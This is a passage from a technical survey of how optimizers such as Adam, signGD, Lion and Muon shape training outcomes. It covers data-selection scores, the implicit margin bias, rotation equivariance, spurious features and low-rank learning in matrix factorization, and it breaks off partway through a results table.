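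Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) compared such scores across five optimizers in *OptiSelect*. At every step they drew twice as many sequences as they needed, scored them with the optimizer's current state, and trained on half. With AdamW, this lowered the loss on the target tasks by 0.119 in a model with 124 million weights and by 0.104 in one with 720 million. With Lion, it lowered the loss by 0.018 in the smaller model and raised it by 0.004 in the larger one.

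Lion's sign rule explains the difference. Suppose a parameter's momentum is 1, and Lion multiplies the momentum by 0.9 and the candidate's gradient by 0.1 before adding them and taking the sign. The sign flips only if the candidate's gradient entry is below $-9$, so nearly all candidates produce the same update and get the same score. Fan and colleagues prove that the spread of the scores shrinks rapidly as momentum becomes more dominant.

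Other differences between candidates don't affect Muon's update. For example, if the momentum is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1, adding a small multiple of another diagonal gradient changes its singular values but not its singular directions. $\mathrm{msign}$ therefore stays the same, and a candidate with that gradient has no effect to first order.

Fan and colleagues also trained with one optimizer while scoring with another's rule. Under AdamW, AdamW's own score worked best. Under a variant of Muon, both AdamW's score and plain gradients beat Muon's own score. An accurate Muon forecast might still be useful, because the experiments used an approximation that takes less compute but responds to changes the true Muon step ignores. Each configuration also ran with only one random seed. When Fan and colleagues counted every sequence the model had to read for scoring, ordinary training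 did better than training with selection for all five optimizers.

Other results suggest that plain gradients are good enough for much of this work. Ren and colleagues quote a comparison from the LESS paper, where the average benchmark score was 46.0 with random data, 47.8 with signGD scores, 49.7 with gradient descent scores and 50.5 with Adam scores. Gradient descent scores kept about 80% of the gain that Adam scores gave over random data, while signGD scores kept 40%. Fan and colleagues likewise found that, when training with AdamW, selecting examples by Lion's sign-based score was hardly better than no selection. Although gradient signs describe Adam's first step well, they predict poorly which examples help over a whole run.

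Starting from gradient descent, Ren and colleagues derived a score that needs only the model's activations and output probabilities, not its gradients. They used it to pick 5% of a set of school mathematics problems and fine-tuned on those with AdamW. A model with 1.5 billion weights then solved 63.6% of test problems, compared with 61.0% for random selection and 58.7% for LESS. A model with 3 billion weights solved 31.3%, compared with 29.5% for random selection and 30.1% for LESS.

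These findings are consistent with the large differences in accuracy that Ding and colleagues and Deng and colleagues measured, because selection needs only a rough ranking that keeps the clearly helpful examples near the top. Still, when Deng and colleagues selected data during training, AdamW-influence outperformed the gradient descent version in all four settings. Plain gradients are reasonable for a first filter, but not for predicting how much the loss on a particular input will change or in which direction.

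The best number of steps ahead for a score to predict depends on the learning rate. In Deng and colleagues' fully connected network, the best number was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

A score for the target task also ignores what happens to the model's other behavior. Measuring that requires a different forecast, because a dot product of zero means only that one particular loss stays the same to first order. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, measure how far the model's output probabilities move on a set of reference prompts. This drift is zero without an update and can never be negative, so it has no first-order term. For small updates it is

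$$\tfrac12 \Delta^\top F \Delta$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, records how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weights. Suppose the reference outputs depend only on the second weight, and $F$ is diagonal with entries 0 and 4. For the training gradient $(3, 1)$, gradient descent and signGD both move the second weight by $\eta$ and cause a drift of $2\eta^2$. SignGD in axes turned by 45 degrees doesn't move it and causes none.

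*SAFE-DRIFT* first calculates the update that helps the target most within limits on drift and update size. When both limits bind, it points along $-(F + \alpha I)^{-1} g$, where $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. With $\alpha = 1$, the example gives $-(3, 0.2)$, so the sensitive second weight hardly moves. The method then looks for training examples whose combined forecast step comes closest to this update. For Adam, it holds each coordinate's scale fixed and omits momentum, so over several steps it has the same weaknesses as the other one-step forecasts.

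### Recognizing a bad forecast

The simplest check is to take the update, measure how the loss changes on a few dozen other inputs, and compare those changes with the forecasts. Repeating this from the same state with half the learning rate also shows what caused any error. If the formula uses the wrong step, for example because it assumes gradient descent, the error halves along with the forecast, so the relative error stays the same. If the formula is right and curvature causes the error, the error falls to about a quarter.

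In Deng and colleagues' fully connected network, assuming the wrong optimizer accounted for a growing share of the forecast error as the learning rate fell. Lowering the learning rate therefore can't fix a forecast that assumes gradient descent when the run uses Adam. Liu and Li found that halving the change to the gradient cut errors to a quarter in smooth networks. In a network with ReLU units, which switch on and off abruptly, the errors shrank more slowly after 12 steps.

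The predicted sign is most likely to be wrong when large contributions nearly cancel, as in the worked example. The ratio $|\sum_i g_i g'_i| / \sum_i |g_i g'_i|$ measures this cancellation. If it is near 1, Adam's rescaling is unlikely to change the predicted sign, but if it is near 0, even the sign is uncertain.

Approximations that take less compute fail in a similar way. Before any fine-tuning, the gradient-free score of Ren and colleagues had roughly the right sizes but nearly random signs. After about 100 updates, roughly 70% of the signs were right, and about 90% among the largest effects. The exact first-order forecast closely matched the measured one-step changes throughout, so the errors came from the additional approximations, not from the Taylor expansion.

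Checking a forecast by retraining takes too much compute over many steps. Deng and colleagues derived an error estimate that needs only the original run. The estimate grows with the learning rate and the size of the forecast displacement. It is also larger for weights with a small second moment, because Adam's division magnifies small mistakes in them. In two small image networks, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89, which is high enough to pick out the examples whose forecasts most need checking.

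## Predicting which classifier a long training run reaches

Forecasts that follow a run update by update become less accurate as the run gets longer. For some classifiers, however, theory predicts the final result without following each update. The prediction depends on the data, the optimizer and, for Adam, the coordinate axes used to represent the data.

### The largest margin, measured in two ways

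A linear classifier gives an input $x$ the label $+1$ if $w \cdot x > 0$ and $-1$ otherwise. Training data are separable if some $w$ labels every example correctly. The usual loss for an example with label $y$ is $\log(1 + e^{-y\,w \cdot x})$. Once $w$ labels every example correctly, making it longer lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. The predictions depend only on the direction of $w$. Many directions fit the data perfectly, and an optimizer's tendency to reach a particular one is called its implicit bias.

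The candidates differ in their margin, which is the score of the worst-placed example when the size of $w$ is held fixed:

$$\max_{\lVert w \rVert \le 1}\ \min_i\ y_i\, w \cdot x_i$$

If size means ordinary length, the margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent tends to the direction that maximizes this distance. If size means the largest entry, every weight has the same cap. Zhang, Zou and Cao proved in 2024 that Adam tends to the largest margin under such a cap if it computes every gradient on the full training set.

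Take one example at $(3, 1)$ with label $+1$ and its mirror image at $(-3, -1)$ with label $-1$. Both move the weights along $(3, 1)$, so under gradient descent the direction of the weights tends to $(3, 1)$ from any starting point. Under SignGD and full-batch Adam, it tends to $(1, 1)$.

| Direction of $w$ | Margin if $w$ has length 1 | Margin if no weight exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $(3, 1)$ | 3.16 | 3.33 |
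| $(1, 1)$ | 2.83 | 4 |

Gradient descent's classifier gives a new input at $(1, -2)$ a positive score, while Adam's gives it a negative one. If we write the same data in axes turned by 45 degrees, Adam's classifier tends to $(1, -1)$ in the new axes, which is $(1.41, 0)$ in the original ones, and it also labels the new input $+1$. The rotation doesn't change gradient descent's result.

With more examples, the loss weights each one by roughly $e^{-y_i\,w \cdot x_i}$. As $w$ grows, only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, still contribute to the gradient. Gradient descent's weights therefore approach a positive combination of support vectors, which is the optimality condition for the largest margin in ordinary distance. SignGD sums the signs of such combinations, which leads to the corresponding condition when the size of each weight is capped.

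These results leave out Adam's $\epsilon$. The gradients shrink towards zero along with the loss, so any fixed $\epsilon$ eventually dominates the divisor. Adam then tends to the classifier with the largest margin in ordinary distance, as gradient descent does. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) follows other recent work in setting $\epsilon$ to zero, because in practice training usually stops long before $\epsilon$ dominates.

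Weight decay also changes the end point, because it stops the weights from growing without limit. At each step, AdamW's decay removes $\eta\lambda|w_i|$ from a weight's size, while a steady gradient adds about $\eta$, so no weight can settle much above $1/\lambda$ in size. With $\lambda = 0.1$, this cap is 10. Xie and Li proved in 2024 that, under some assumptions, the weights AdamW converges to satisfy the first-order conditions for minimizing the loss with a cap of this kind.

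### When Adam sees one example at a time

Language models are trained on small random batches, and training this way changes which solution Adam reaches, even for a linear classifier. Gradient descent favors the same solution at any batch size. But when Baek and colleagues trained on ten random points in 50 dimensions, Adam with a batch size of 1 reached a different solution from full-batch Adam, one closer to gradient descent's.

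Batch size affects the direction Adam moves in because Adam squares each batch's gradient before averaging. Suppose two examples have gradients $(1, 1)$ and $(2, -2)$. Their sum is $(3, -1)$, and full-batch Adam steps along the signs of that sum, $(1, -1)$. If Adam processes the examples separately, its second moment averages the squares 1 and 4 for both weights. Adam then divides both weights' steps by the same number, so over a pass through the data it moves along $(3, -1)$, as gradient descent would.

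Baek and colleagues proved that when all entries of each example have the same absolute value, Adam with a batch size of 1 approaches the classifier with the largest margin in ordinary distance, provided the loss goes to zero and the learning rate decays suitably. One of their datasets consists of $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, $(2, 2, 2, -2)$, $(3, 3, -3, -3)$ and $(4, -4, 4, -4)$, all with label $+1$. The largest margin in ordinary distance lies along $(19, 13, 11, 5)$, while maximizing the margin under a cap on each weight's size requires the first two weights to be equal. Their runs confirmed that full-batch and single-example Adam approach different limits.

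For other data, the limit depends on the examples in a more complicated way. If $\beta_2$ is close to 1, and we flip the sign of every example labelled $-1$, the limit satisfies

$$w \propto \frac{\sum_i c_i x_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2 x_i^2}}$$

where the division is entry by entry and the weights $c_i$ are zero for all but the support vectors. The $c_i$ themselves depend on $w$. Baek and colleagues therefore start with a guess, solve the margin problem it defines, read off new values of $c_i$ and repeat. They have no proof that this procedure converges, but on the random points it found the direction that Adam actually took.

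The formula also implies that the cap result still holds when there is a single support vector, because the formula then reduces to $x/|x|$, the signs of that vector. Adam therefore still reaches $(1, 1)$ when trained on $(3, 1)$ and its mirror image one at a time. The same happened with four examples that each had one large entry, from 1 to 8, and 0.1 everywhere else.

Signum, the sign rule with momentum, behaves more predictably because it averages gradients before it takes signs. Baek and colleagues proved that it comes arbitrarily close to the largest margin under a cap at any batch size, if its momentum parameter is close enough to 1. The permitted gap between the parameter and 1 shrinks roughly with the square of the number of batches in a pass through the data. With ten batches, the proof requires a parameter above 0.997, although 0.99 was enough in their experiment. With a thousand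 batches, it would require more than 0.9999997, so the guarantee is of little use for training on a large dataset.

A prediction about Adam therefore has to account for batch size. Baek and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why Adam's advantage over SGD shrinks with small batches, but they tested only linear classifiers.

### From linear classifiers to networks

Part of the margin theory carries over to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha^L$ for some fixed $L$. For example, a two-layer ReLU network without biases is homogeneous with $L = 2$. The scale of the weights again doesn't affect the predicted label, so one can ask which direction they settle into. Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024) showed in *Flavors of Margin* that, for steepest descent with infinitely small steps, any limit of this direction satisfies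 the first-order optimality (KKT) conditions for the largest margin in the optimizer's own norm.

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the result to momentum, Adam and Muon. Adam isn't steepest descent, because its numerator and denominator average gradients over different periods. The proof shows that, as the learning rate decays, Adam's step approaches the sign of every gradient entry that is large compared with the whole gradient. The weights for the remaining entries only need to move no faster than the learning rate on average. Adam's limit therefore satisfies the conditions for the largest margin under a cap on every weight.

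The theorem assumes that training is a continuous flow on the full dataset, that $\epsilon$ is zero and that the direction of the weights converges. For $L = 2$, the learning rate must also fall faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$. The network must be smooth, which excludes ordinary ReLU units but allows squared ones. The proof would cover ReLU networks if each neuron eventually stopped switching on and off for each training example, but in Gronich and Vardi's experiments some neurons appeared to keep switching.

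Even so, those experiments matched the predicted pattern. They used small networks trained to tell even from odd digits on 2,048 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent reached the largest margin for a given ordinary length of the weights, signum and Adam for a given cap on each weight, and Muon for a given cap on each matrix's largest singular value. This held for both kinds of ReLU. Signum reached a larger margin than Adam for a given cap on each weight, as one would expect if Adam's bias comes from its similarity to a sign rule. Because training continued to a loss of $10^{-8}$, keeping $\epsilon$ negligible required setting it to $10^{-20}$.

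When Muon trains the matrices $W_k$ and Adam trains the remaining weights $u$, the two biases combine into one norm:

$$\max\Big\{\frac{\eta_{\text{Adam}}}{\eta_{\text{Muon}}}\,\max_k \sigma_{\max}(W_k),\ \max_j |u_j|\Big\}$$

Here $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value. The learning rates appear because each one limits how fast its part of the network can grow. Changing their ratio can therefore change which classifier a very long run approaches, as well as how fast it gets there.

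However, classifiers with very different shapes can satisfy the KKT conditions. Vasudeva and colleagues give an example from a separable version of their problem, where a straight boundary and a bent one both satisfy the conditions, for ordinary length as well as for a cap. Predicting which one a network learns requires following its neurons during training.

### Why gradient descent learns a straight boundary and signGD a bent one

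Vasudeva and colleagues did this for data in three round clusters. Half the examples have label $+1$ and come from two clusters, one above the other. The rest have label $-1$ and come from one cluster to their left. In the settings that DePavia and colleagues later used, the $+1$ clusters are centred at $(2.66, 1.15)$ and $(2.66, -1.15)$, the $-1$ cluster is centred at $(-2.90, 0)$, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. The first coordinate alone nearly separates the classes. The best possible boundary also uses the second coordinate and bends around the $-1$ cluster, approximately along $x_1 = -|x_2|/4.83$.

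The network has one hidden layer:

$$f(x) = \sum_k a_k\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Each output weight $a_k$ is $+1$ or $-1$ and stays fixed, so training changes only the $w_k$. To keep the mathematics manageable, the loss is the average of $-y f(x)$ over the whole distribution. The descent direction for one neuron is then

$$-\nabla_{w_k} = a_k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,y\,x \;\text{ over inputs with } w_k \cdot x > 0\,\big]$$

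where inputs that don't activate the neuron count as zero.

For a neuron with $a_k = +1$, the first entry of this average is always positive. The $+1$ clusters lie to the right, and the $-1$ cluster lies to the left but enters the average with its sign reversed, so both classes push the neuron to the right. In the second entry, the upper and lower clusters push in opposite directions and cancel unless the neuron responds more to one of them. For a neuron that leans upwards at 45 degrees, the formula gives a descent direction of $(1.285, 0.065)$.

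Gradient descent moves this neuron twenty times as far to the right as upwards, so the neuron turns towards the horizontal axis. As it turns, its responses to the two $+1$ clusters become more similar and the upward part of its update shrinks. Eventually, all neurons point along $(1, 0)$ or $(-1, 0)$, depending on the sign of $a_k$. The network then computes a multiple of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1) = x_1$, and its boundary is the straight line $x_1 = 0$.

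SignGD ignores the sizes and steps along $(1, 1)$. A neuron that leans upwards, however slightly, ends up at 45 degrees, and one that leans downwards ends up along $(1, -1)$. The neurons with $a_k = -1$ move in the opposite direction. When they lean upwards, the step pushes them down, and vice versa, so they zigzag around the axis and settle along $(-1, 0)$. With equal numbers leaning up and down, the network computes a multiple of

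$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1)$$

This is zero along $x_1 = -|x_2|/3$, a boundary that bends around the $-1$ cluster.

Vasudeva and colleagues call gradient descent's preference for the straight line a simplicity bias and describe signGD's neurons as richer. In their simulations, Adam with momentum behaved like signGD, including with the usual logistic loss and a finite sample. They also proved that, in a simplified case where each cluster shrinks to a point, Adam with $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ near 1 learns a more bent boundary than gradient descent. Training with batches of 50 made Adam's boundary less bent, which fits what Baek and colleagues found for linear classifiers.

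However, Adam's richer boundary was only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points more accurate in the simulations. For the wider clusters described above, an exact calculation from the cluster positions shows that the bent boundary misclassifies more inputs than the straight line, about 0.33% compared with 0.29%. It resembles the ideal boundary in shape but bends too sharply. The proof by Vasudeva and colleagues that a bent boundary makes fewer errors applies to clusters that are narrower relative to the distances between them.

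### The same clusters, turned by 5.6 degrees

DePavia and colleagues rotated these data by $\pi/32$, or 5.6 degrees. Gradient descent's boundary rotated with the data, as equivariance requires. Adam and signGD now also learned a straight boundary, along $x_1 = -x_2$, but it was worse than gradient descent's.

To see why, take a neuron with $a_k = +1$ that leans downwards at 45 degrees, and turn it together with the data.

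| Data | Descent direction in the network's axes | signGD step |
|---|---|---|
| Original | $(1.285, -0.065)$ | $(1, -1)$ |
| Turned by 5.6 degrees | $(1.285, 0.062)$ | $(1, 1)$ |

The descent direction is the same arrow, turned by 5.6 degrees. Its length hasn't changed, but its second entry has crossed zero, and signGD responds only to signs. If the direction was $(A, B)$ before a rotation by $\gamma$, its second entry afterwards is

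$$A \sin\gamma + B \cos\gamma$$

For 5.6 degrees, this is positive unless $B$ is below $-0.098A$. The difference between the left and right clusters makes $A$ large enough that $0.098A$ outweighs the push from the lower cluster, so a neuron that leans downwards gets the same step as one that leans upwards. Some neurons that lean more steeply still have a negative second entry, but signGD's steps turn them towards 45 degrees, where the entry becomes positive.

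All neurons with $a_k = +1$ thus end up along $(1, 1)$, and those with $a_k = -1$ along $(-1, -1)$, so the network computes a multiple of $x_1 + x_2$. Each neuron's lean, which produced the bend before, no longer affects the result. With the cluster positions above, this boundary misclassifies about 3.0% of inputs, ten times as many as gradient descent's. The boundary stays in place as the data are rotated further. At 45 degrees it coincides with gradient descent's, so the two optimizers are equally good there.

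The theorem by DePavia and colleagues covers every angle up to 45 degrees, but only for suitable clusters. The smaller the angle, the more the classes must differ along the first coordinate. The clusters above don't meet this condition at 5.6 degrees, so the evidence for that angle comes from simulations with 10,000 samples. The straight boundary appeared with both signGD and Adam, and it remained when the network had biases and trainable output weights. These results show that Adam's preference for bent boundaries can disappear after a small rotation, but all the data are two-dimensional and synthetic, so they don't show how often this happens with real data.

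### Choosing Adam's axes from average gradients

If the trouble comes from the axes, a possible remedy is to let the problem determine them. DePavia and colleagues do this with the expected gradient outer product, a matrix that records which combinations of weights tend to have large gradients together:

$$P = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \rho}\big[\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)\,\nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta)^\top\big]$$

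Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the training loss and $\theta$ the flattened list of weights. The distribution $\rho$ must look the same from every direction, like a Gaussian centred on zero. The method has three steps, and the first two take place before training:

1. Draw random weights from $\rho$, compute the gradient at each draw and average the outer products to estimate $P$.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of $P$ and collect them as the columns of a matrix $V$.
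3. Run Adam on the loss $\mathcal{L}(V\theta)$, so that each of its coordinates is the weight along one eigenvector.

The proof that this restores equivariance is short. Rotating the input data has the same effect as rotating the first layer's weights, so the loss on rotated data is $\mathcal{L}(Q\theta)$ for some rotation $Q$ of the weights. By the chain rule, its gradient is $Q^\top \nabla\mathcal{L}(Q\theta)$. Since $\rho$ looks the same from every direction, the new average is $Q^\top P Q$, and its eigenvectors are $Q^\top V$. The loss that Adam now receives is

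$$\mathcal{L}\big(Q\,Q^\top V\theta\big) = \mathcal{L}(V\theta)$$

This is the same function that Adam received before the rotation, so from the same starting values Adam takes the same steps, and the learned boundary rotates with the data. The argument works for any deterministic optimizer that uses only gradients and past weights. As with SOAP, the argument requires a consistent choice among eigenvectors when eigenvalues are equal.

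Equivariance guarantees the same classifier at every angle, but not necessarily a good one. DePavia and colleagues got the bent boundary back only after raising $\epsilon$ from $10^{-8}$ to 3. The new axes were also necessary, because with the larger $\epsilon$ alone, Adam's boundary was nearly straight even on the unrotated data. A plausible reason for the large $\epsilon$ is that the gradient along some eigenvectors is almost zero, and with a tiny $\epsilon$ Adam would still take full-sized steps along them.

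The method is also impractical for large networks, because $P$ has as many rows and columns as the network has weights. Shampoo and SOAP need much less memory, and DePavia and colleagues show that the first layer's input-side matrix is enough to make them equivariant to rotations of the data. For this to hold, implementations that recompute the matrix only occasionally must compute it at the first step.

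### Misleading features in images and text

The claim that Adam learns richer features would matter most for data with a spurious feature, one that predicts the label during training but not afterwards. Vasudeva and colleagues compared SGD and Adam on seven such tasks. In the first, they added a small coloured patch to MNIST digits, red for a 0 and green for a 1 or 2, and swapped the colours at test time.

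In the Dominoes task, each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photo of a car or truck. The photo determines the label, but the digit also matches the label in 95% of training images. In the Boolean task, each input is a list of 50 values, each $+1$ or $-1$. A complicated function of eight of the values determines the label, and one other value matches the label 90% of the time.

The researchers fine-tuned pretrained models on the other four tasks, which are standard benchmarks: birds on land or water backgrounds (Waterbirds), hair colour in photos of celebrities (CelebA), relations between sentences (MultiNLI) and toxic comments (CivilComments). For these and for Dominoes, the table gives accuracy on the worst group of test examples, usually one in which the spurious feature points to the wrong label.

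| Task | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST with swapped patches | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes, digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Dominoes, last layer retrained on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean features | 89.6% | 97.9% |
| Waterbirds | 72.0% | 73.4% |
| CelebA | 67.6% | 68.2% |
| MultiNLI | 54.4% | 67.2% |
| CivilComments | 43.7% | 69.6% |

Adam did better in every row, and several details suggest that it learned different features. On the MNIST task, the network trained with SGD agreed with a linear model on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for Adam. On Dominoes, retraining the last layer tests which information the earlier layers contain, and Adam's contained more about the photo. Before retraining, both networks still relied heavily on the digit, and both scored close to zero when the digit agreed with the label in 99% of training images.

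The Boolean task gives the cleanest comparison, because Vasudeva and colleagues tried several learning rates for each optimizer and compared the networks at a similar training loss. They retrained the last layer to predict either the true function or the spurious value. The correlation with the true function was 0.51 for SGD and 0.87 for Adam, while the correlation with the spurious value was 0.78 for SGD and 0.36 for Adam. Adam's networks learned the spurious value early and later lost most of it. Longer training didn't close the gap between the optimizers, but the initial weights affected it. With PyTorch's default initialization, SGD reached 95.6% and Adam 97.3%.

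The benchmark results are less convincing. The differences on Waterbirds and CelebA are smaller than the variation between runs. On CivilComments, SGD was also 11 points behind in average accuracy, so it may have trained the model poorly. MultiNLI is better evidence, since the average accuracies differed by less than 2 points. Tuning was uneven on both image benchmarks, where SGD used settings from earlier work and Adam's came from a small search over learning rates and weight decays.

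### Whether natural data have favourable axes

A linear example shows how these results could depend on the axes. Suppose the training data consist of the input $(3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$ with label $+1$ and, as before, its mirror image. The first entry is a spurious feature concentrated in one coordinate, like a patch that covers a few pixels. The other five entries form the real feature. At test time the spurious entry changes sign, so the input becomes $(-3, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1)$.

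Gradient descent's weights are proportional to the training input, so the test score is $-9 + 5 = -4$, which is wrong. SignGD's weights are all equal, so its score is $-3 + 5 = 2$, which is right. If the real feature is instead the concentrated one and the spurious feature is spread over five coordinates, the test input is $(3, -1, -1, -1, -1, -1)$. Gradient descent then scores $9 - 5 = 4$ and is right, while signGD scores $3 - 5 = -2$ and is wrong.

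SignGD thus favours whichever feature is spread over more coordinates, whether or not it is the useful one. In a random basis, this preference disappears on average. The signGD step averaged over all rotations points along the negative gradient, because only the gradient distinguishes one direction from another.

The claim by Vasudeva and colleagues therefore holds only relative to a basis. Adam can learn features that gradient descent neglects if those features have their own coordinates or are spread over many coordinates with small gradients. In the three-cluster example, the second coordinate carried exactly the information that gradient descent ignored. The Boolean task also meets the condition by design, since each relevant value is a separate input. In the MNIST task, the patch covers four pixel positions and the digit many more, which matches the favourable version of the linear example.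 In Waterbirds, the background can fill most of a picture, so the same reasoning gives no reason to expect Adam to discount it. This is consistent with the small difference there, though a pretrained network with many layers is very different from a linear classifier.

The image and text results could mean that natural data usually come in a favourable basis, since pixels and words are not arbitrary coordinates. Maes and colleagues found that training is slower along random axes, which fits this explanation but concerns only training speed. Neither Vasudeva and colleagues nor DePavia and colleagues repeated the image or text tasks in a rotated basis, so the explanation remains untested for spurious features.

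To test whether Adam's 86% on the MNIST task depends on the pixel axes, one could flatten each image into a list of pixel values, apply the same random rotation to every list in the training and test sets, and train the same fully connected network. If the network's initial weights come from a Gaussian distribution, SGD should still score about 66.6%, with the usual variation between runs. Adam's score should fall if it depends on the pixel axes. If it stays at 86%, Adam's advantage on this task must have a cause other than the alignment between features and pixels. Convolutional networks and transformers can't take inputs rotated in this way, but one could rotate the gradients that go into Adam, as Maes and colleagues did, and measure accuracy on the worst group instead of speed.

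## Predicting what is learned by weights that act only through their product

Weight matrices that act only through their product allow a cleaner experiment than rotating a network's inputs, which changes the data it learns from. Rotating both matrices together, without changing their product, leaves the model's function, the data and the loss unchanged. If the original and rotated models compute different functions after identical training, the optimizer caused the difference.

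### Pairs of matrices that can rotate together

Singh calls this freedom a gauge symmetry. In the simplest case, multiplying both $U$ and $V$ on the right by the same rotation $Q$ leaves the product $UV^\top$ unchanged.

Attention has the same structure. In each attention head, a query matrix $W_Q$ and a key matrix $W_K$ turn a token's vector $x$ into a query and a key. The score that controls how much token $i$ draws on token $j$ is, up to a constant, the dot product

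$$(W_Q x_i) \cdot (W_K x_j) = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$$

Replacing $W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $AW_Q$ and $AW_K$, for a rotation $A$, leaves every attention score unchanged because $A^\top A = I$ cancels in the product $W_Q^\top W_K$. The head's value and output matrices have a similar symmetry. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) counts 580,608 independent rotations of both kinds in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, or about 0.5% of its parameter count.

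This freedom depends on the architecture. Biases on queries and keys preserve the symmetry if they rotate too, but Silverstein and colleagues deliberately remove the symmetry by adding biases that training doesn't change. Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of query and key coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position. The query and key matrices can then rotate freely only within those pairs, but the embeddings don't restrict the value and output matrices.

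Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to fine-tune large models, freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices $B$ and $A$, and the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner dimension of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 weights instead of 16.8 million. For any orthogonal matrix $Q$, the pair $(BQ, Q^\top A)$ gives the same product as $(B, A)$, so LoRA has the same gauge symmetry.

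### Why gradient descent learns the strongest directions first

When many products fit the data equally well, gradient descent from a small start tends to find one of low rank, with only a few singular directions of appreciable size. The reason is visible in a single direction. Let its strength be $w = uv$, with $u = v = \sqrt w$, and let the loss be $\tfrac12(uv - s)^2$, so that $s$ is the strength it should reach. The gradient with respect to $u$ is $v(w - s)$, and in the limit of small steps gradient descent gives

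$$\dot w = \dot u v + u \dot v = 2w\,(s - w)$$

While $w$ is small, it grows like $e^{2st}$. Strong directions therefore grow at a higher exponential rate, and this difference has a larger effect the longer the growth phase lasts.

Suppose the target has singular values 3 and 1 and both directions start at $10^{-6}$. When the strong direction reaches 90% of its target, the weak one is still at 0.0003. If both start at $10^{-12}$ instead, the weak one is only at $3 \times 10^{-8}$ at that point. If the strong direction alone fits the data, training ends before the weak one has grown, and the learned product is close to rank 1.

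This calculation assumes that the two directions don't interact. The same behavior without that assumption is called *greedy low-rank learning*. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) compares the start of training to power iteration, in which repeated multiplication by a matrix turns almost any vector towards the matrix's leading eigenvector. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) proves that, if the weights start small enough, the fitted matrix passes close to the target's best rank-1 approximation, then its best rank-2 approximation, and so on.

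According to *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank* (2024), a singular value $\sigma$ of a product of $L$ matrices grows at a rate proportional to $\sigma^{2-2/L}$, so small values grow even more slowly when $L$ is larger. Sabanayagam and Lucey (2026) calculate in *Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* that making the starting value a thousand times smaller adds a fixed amount to the delay with two matrices, but makes the delay about ten times longer with three.

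SignGD removes this delay. If the singular directions lie along the weights' own axes, both $u$ and $v$ grow at a constant rate regardless of $s$, so $\sqrt w$ grows linearly. In the example, the weak direction is fully learned at time 1.00, before the strong one reaches 90% of its target at time 1.64. Adam behaves similarly as long as the gradients are well above $\epsilon$, which is true here because $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$ and the factors start near $10^{-3}$.

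Sabanayagam and Lucey warn that fast growth of weak directions doesn't always mean a higher final rank. In their model, signGD also takes finite time to remove a direction that the target lacks, whereas gradient descent shrinks it ever more slowly and never fully removes it. But if the measurements don't determine the direction's strength, nothing pulls it back to zero.

### Nine optimizers and a matrix with a known answer

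Singh tested the prediction on matrix sensing, where the task is to reconstruct a hidden matrix from measurements that are weighted sums of its entries. The hidden matrix was 40 by 40 and had rank 3. Specifying such a matrix takes 231 numbers, and Singh supplied 462 random measurements. These are far too few to determine the 1,600 entries of a general matrix, so infinitely many matrices fit them perfectly.

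The factors $U$ and $V$ were also 40 by 40, which allows any rank, and their entries started at about $10^{-3}$. Training continued until the loss fell below $10^{-7}$. The recovery error is the distance from the hidden matrix divided by that matrix's size, so 0 is perfect and an all-zero guess scores 1. The effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \pi_i \log \pi_i\Big), \qquad \pi_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}$$

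Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while the values 3 and 1 give 1.75.

| Optimizer | Equivariant to the gauge rotation | Recovery error | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | yes | 0.000 | 2.95 |
| Gradient descent | yes | 0.131 | 4.51 |
| Scalar-Adam | yes | 0.201 | 5.43 |
| Shampoo | yes | 0.286 | 6.95 |
| Lion | no | 0.425 | 10.58 |
| Signum | no | 0.445 | 7.83 |
| RMSProp | no | 0.527 | 12.80 |
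| Adafactor | no | 0.543 | 10.72 |
| Adam | no | 0.573 | 14.37 |

The two groups' errors don't overlap in any of the three random seeds, although the margin is narrow. The worst equivariant run had an error of 0.313, and the best run in the other group had an error of 0.337.

These figures use the learning rate that gave each optimizer its best recovery, which one can only choose when the answer is known. At the rate that fitted the data fastest, Muon's error would have been about 0.91. The choice hardly matters for Adam, whose error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 at five learning rates spanning two orders of magnitude. Making the initial weights ten times larger raised gradient descent's error from 0.131 to 0.318 and left Adam's almost unchanged, as expected if only gradient descent relies on a long growth phase.

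The grouping became less tidy when Singh moved to larger matrices, ten seeds and twice as many training steps.

| Matrix size | Gradient descent | Scalar-Adam | Shampoo | Adam | Signum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
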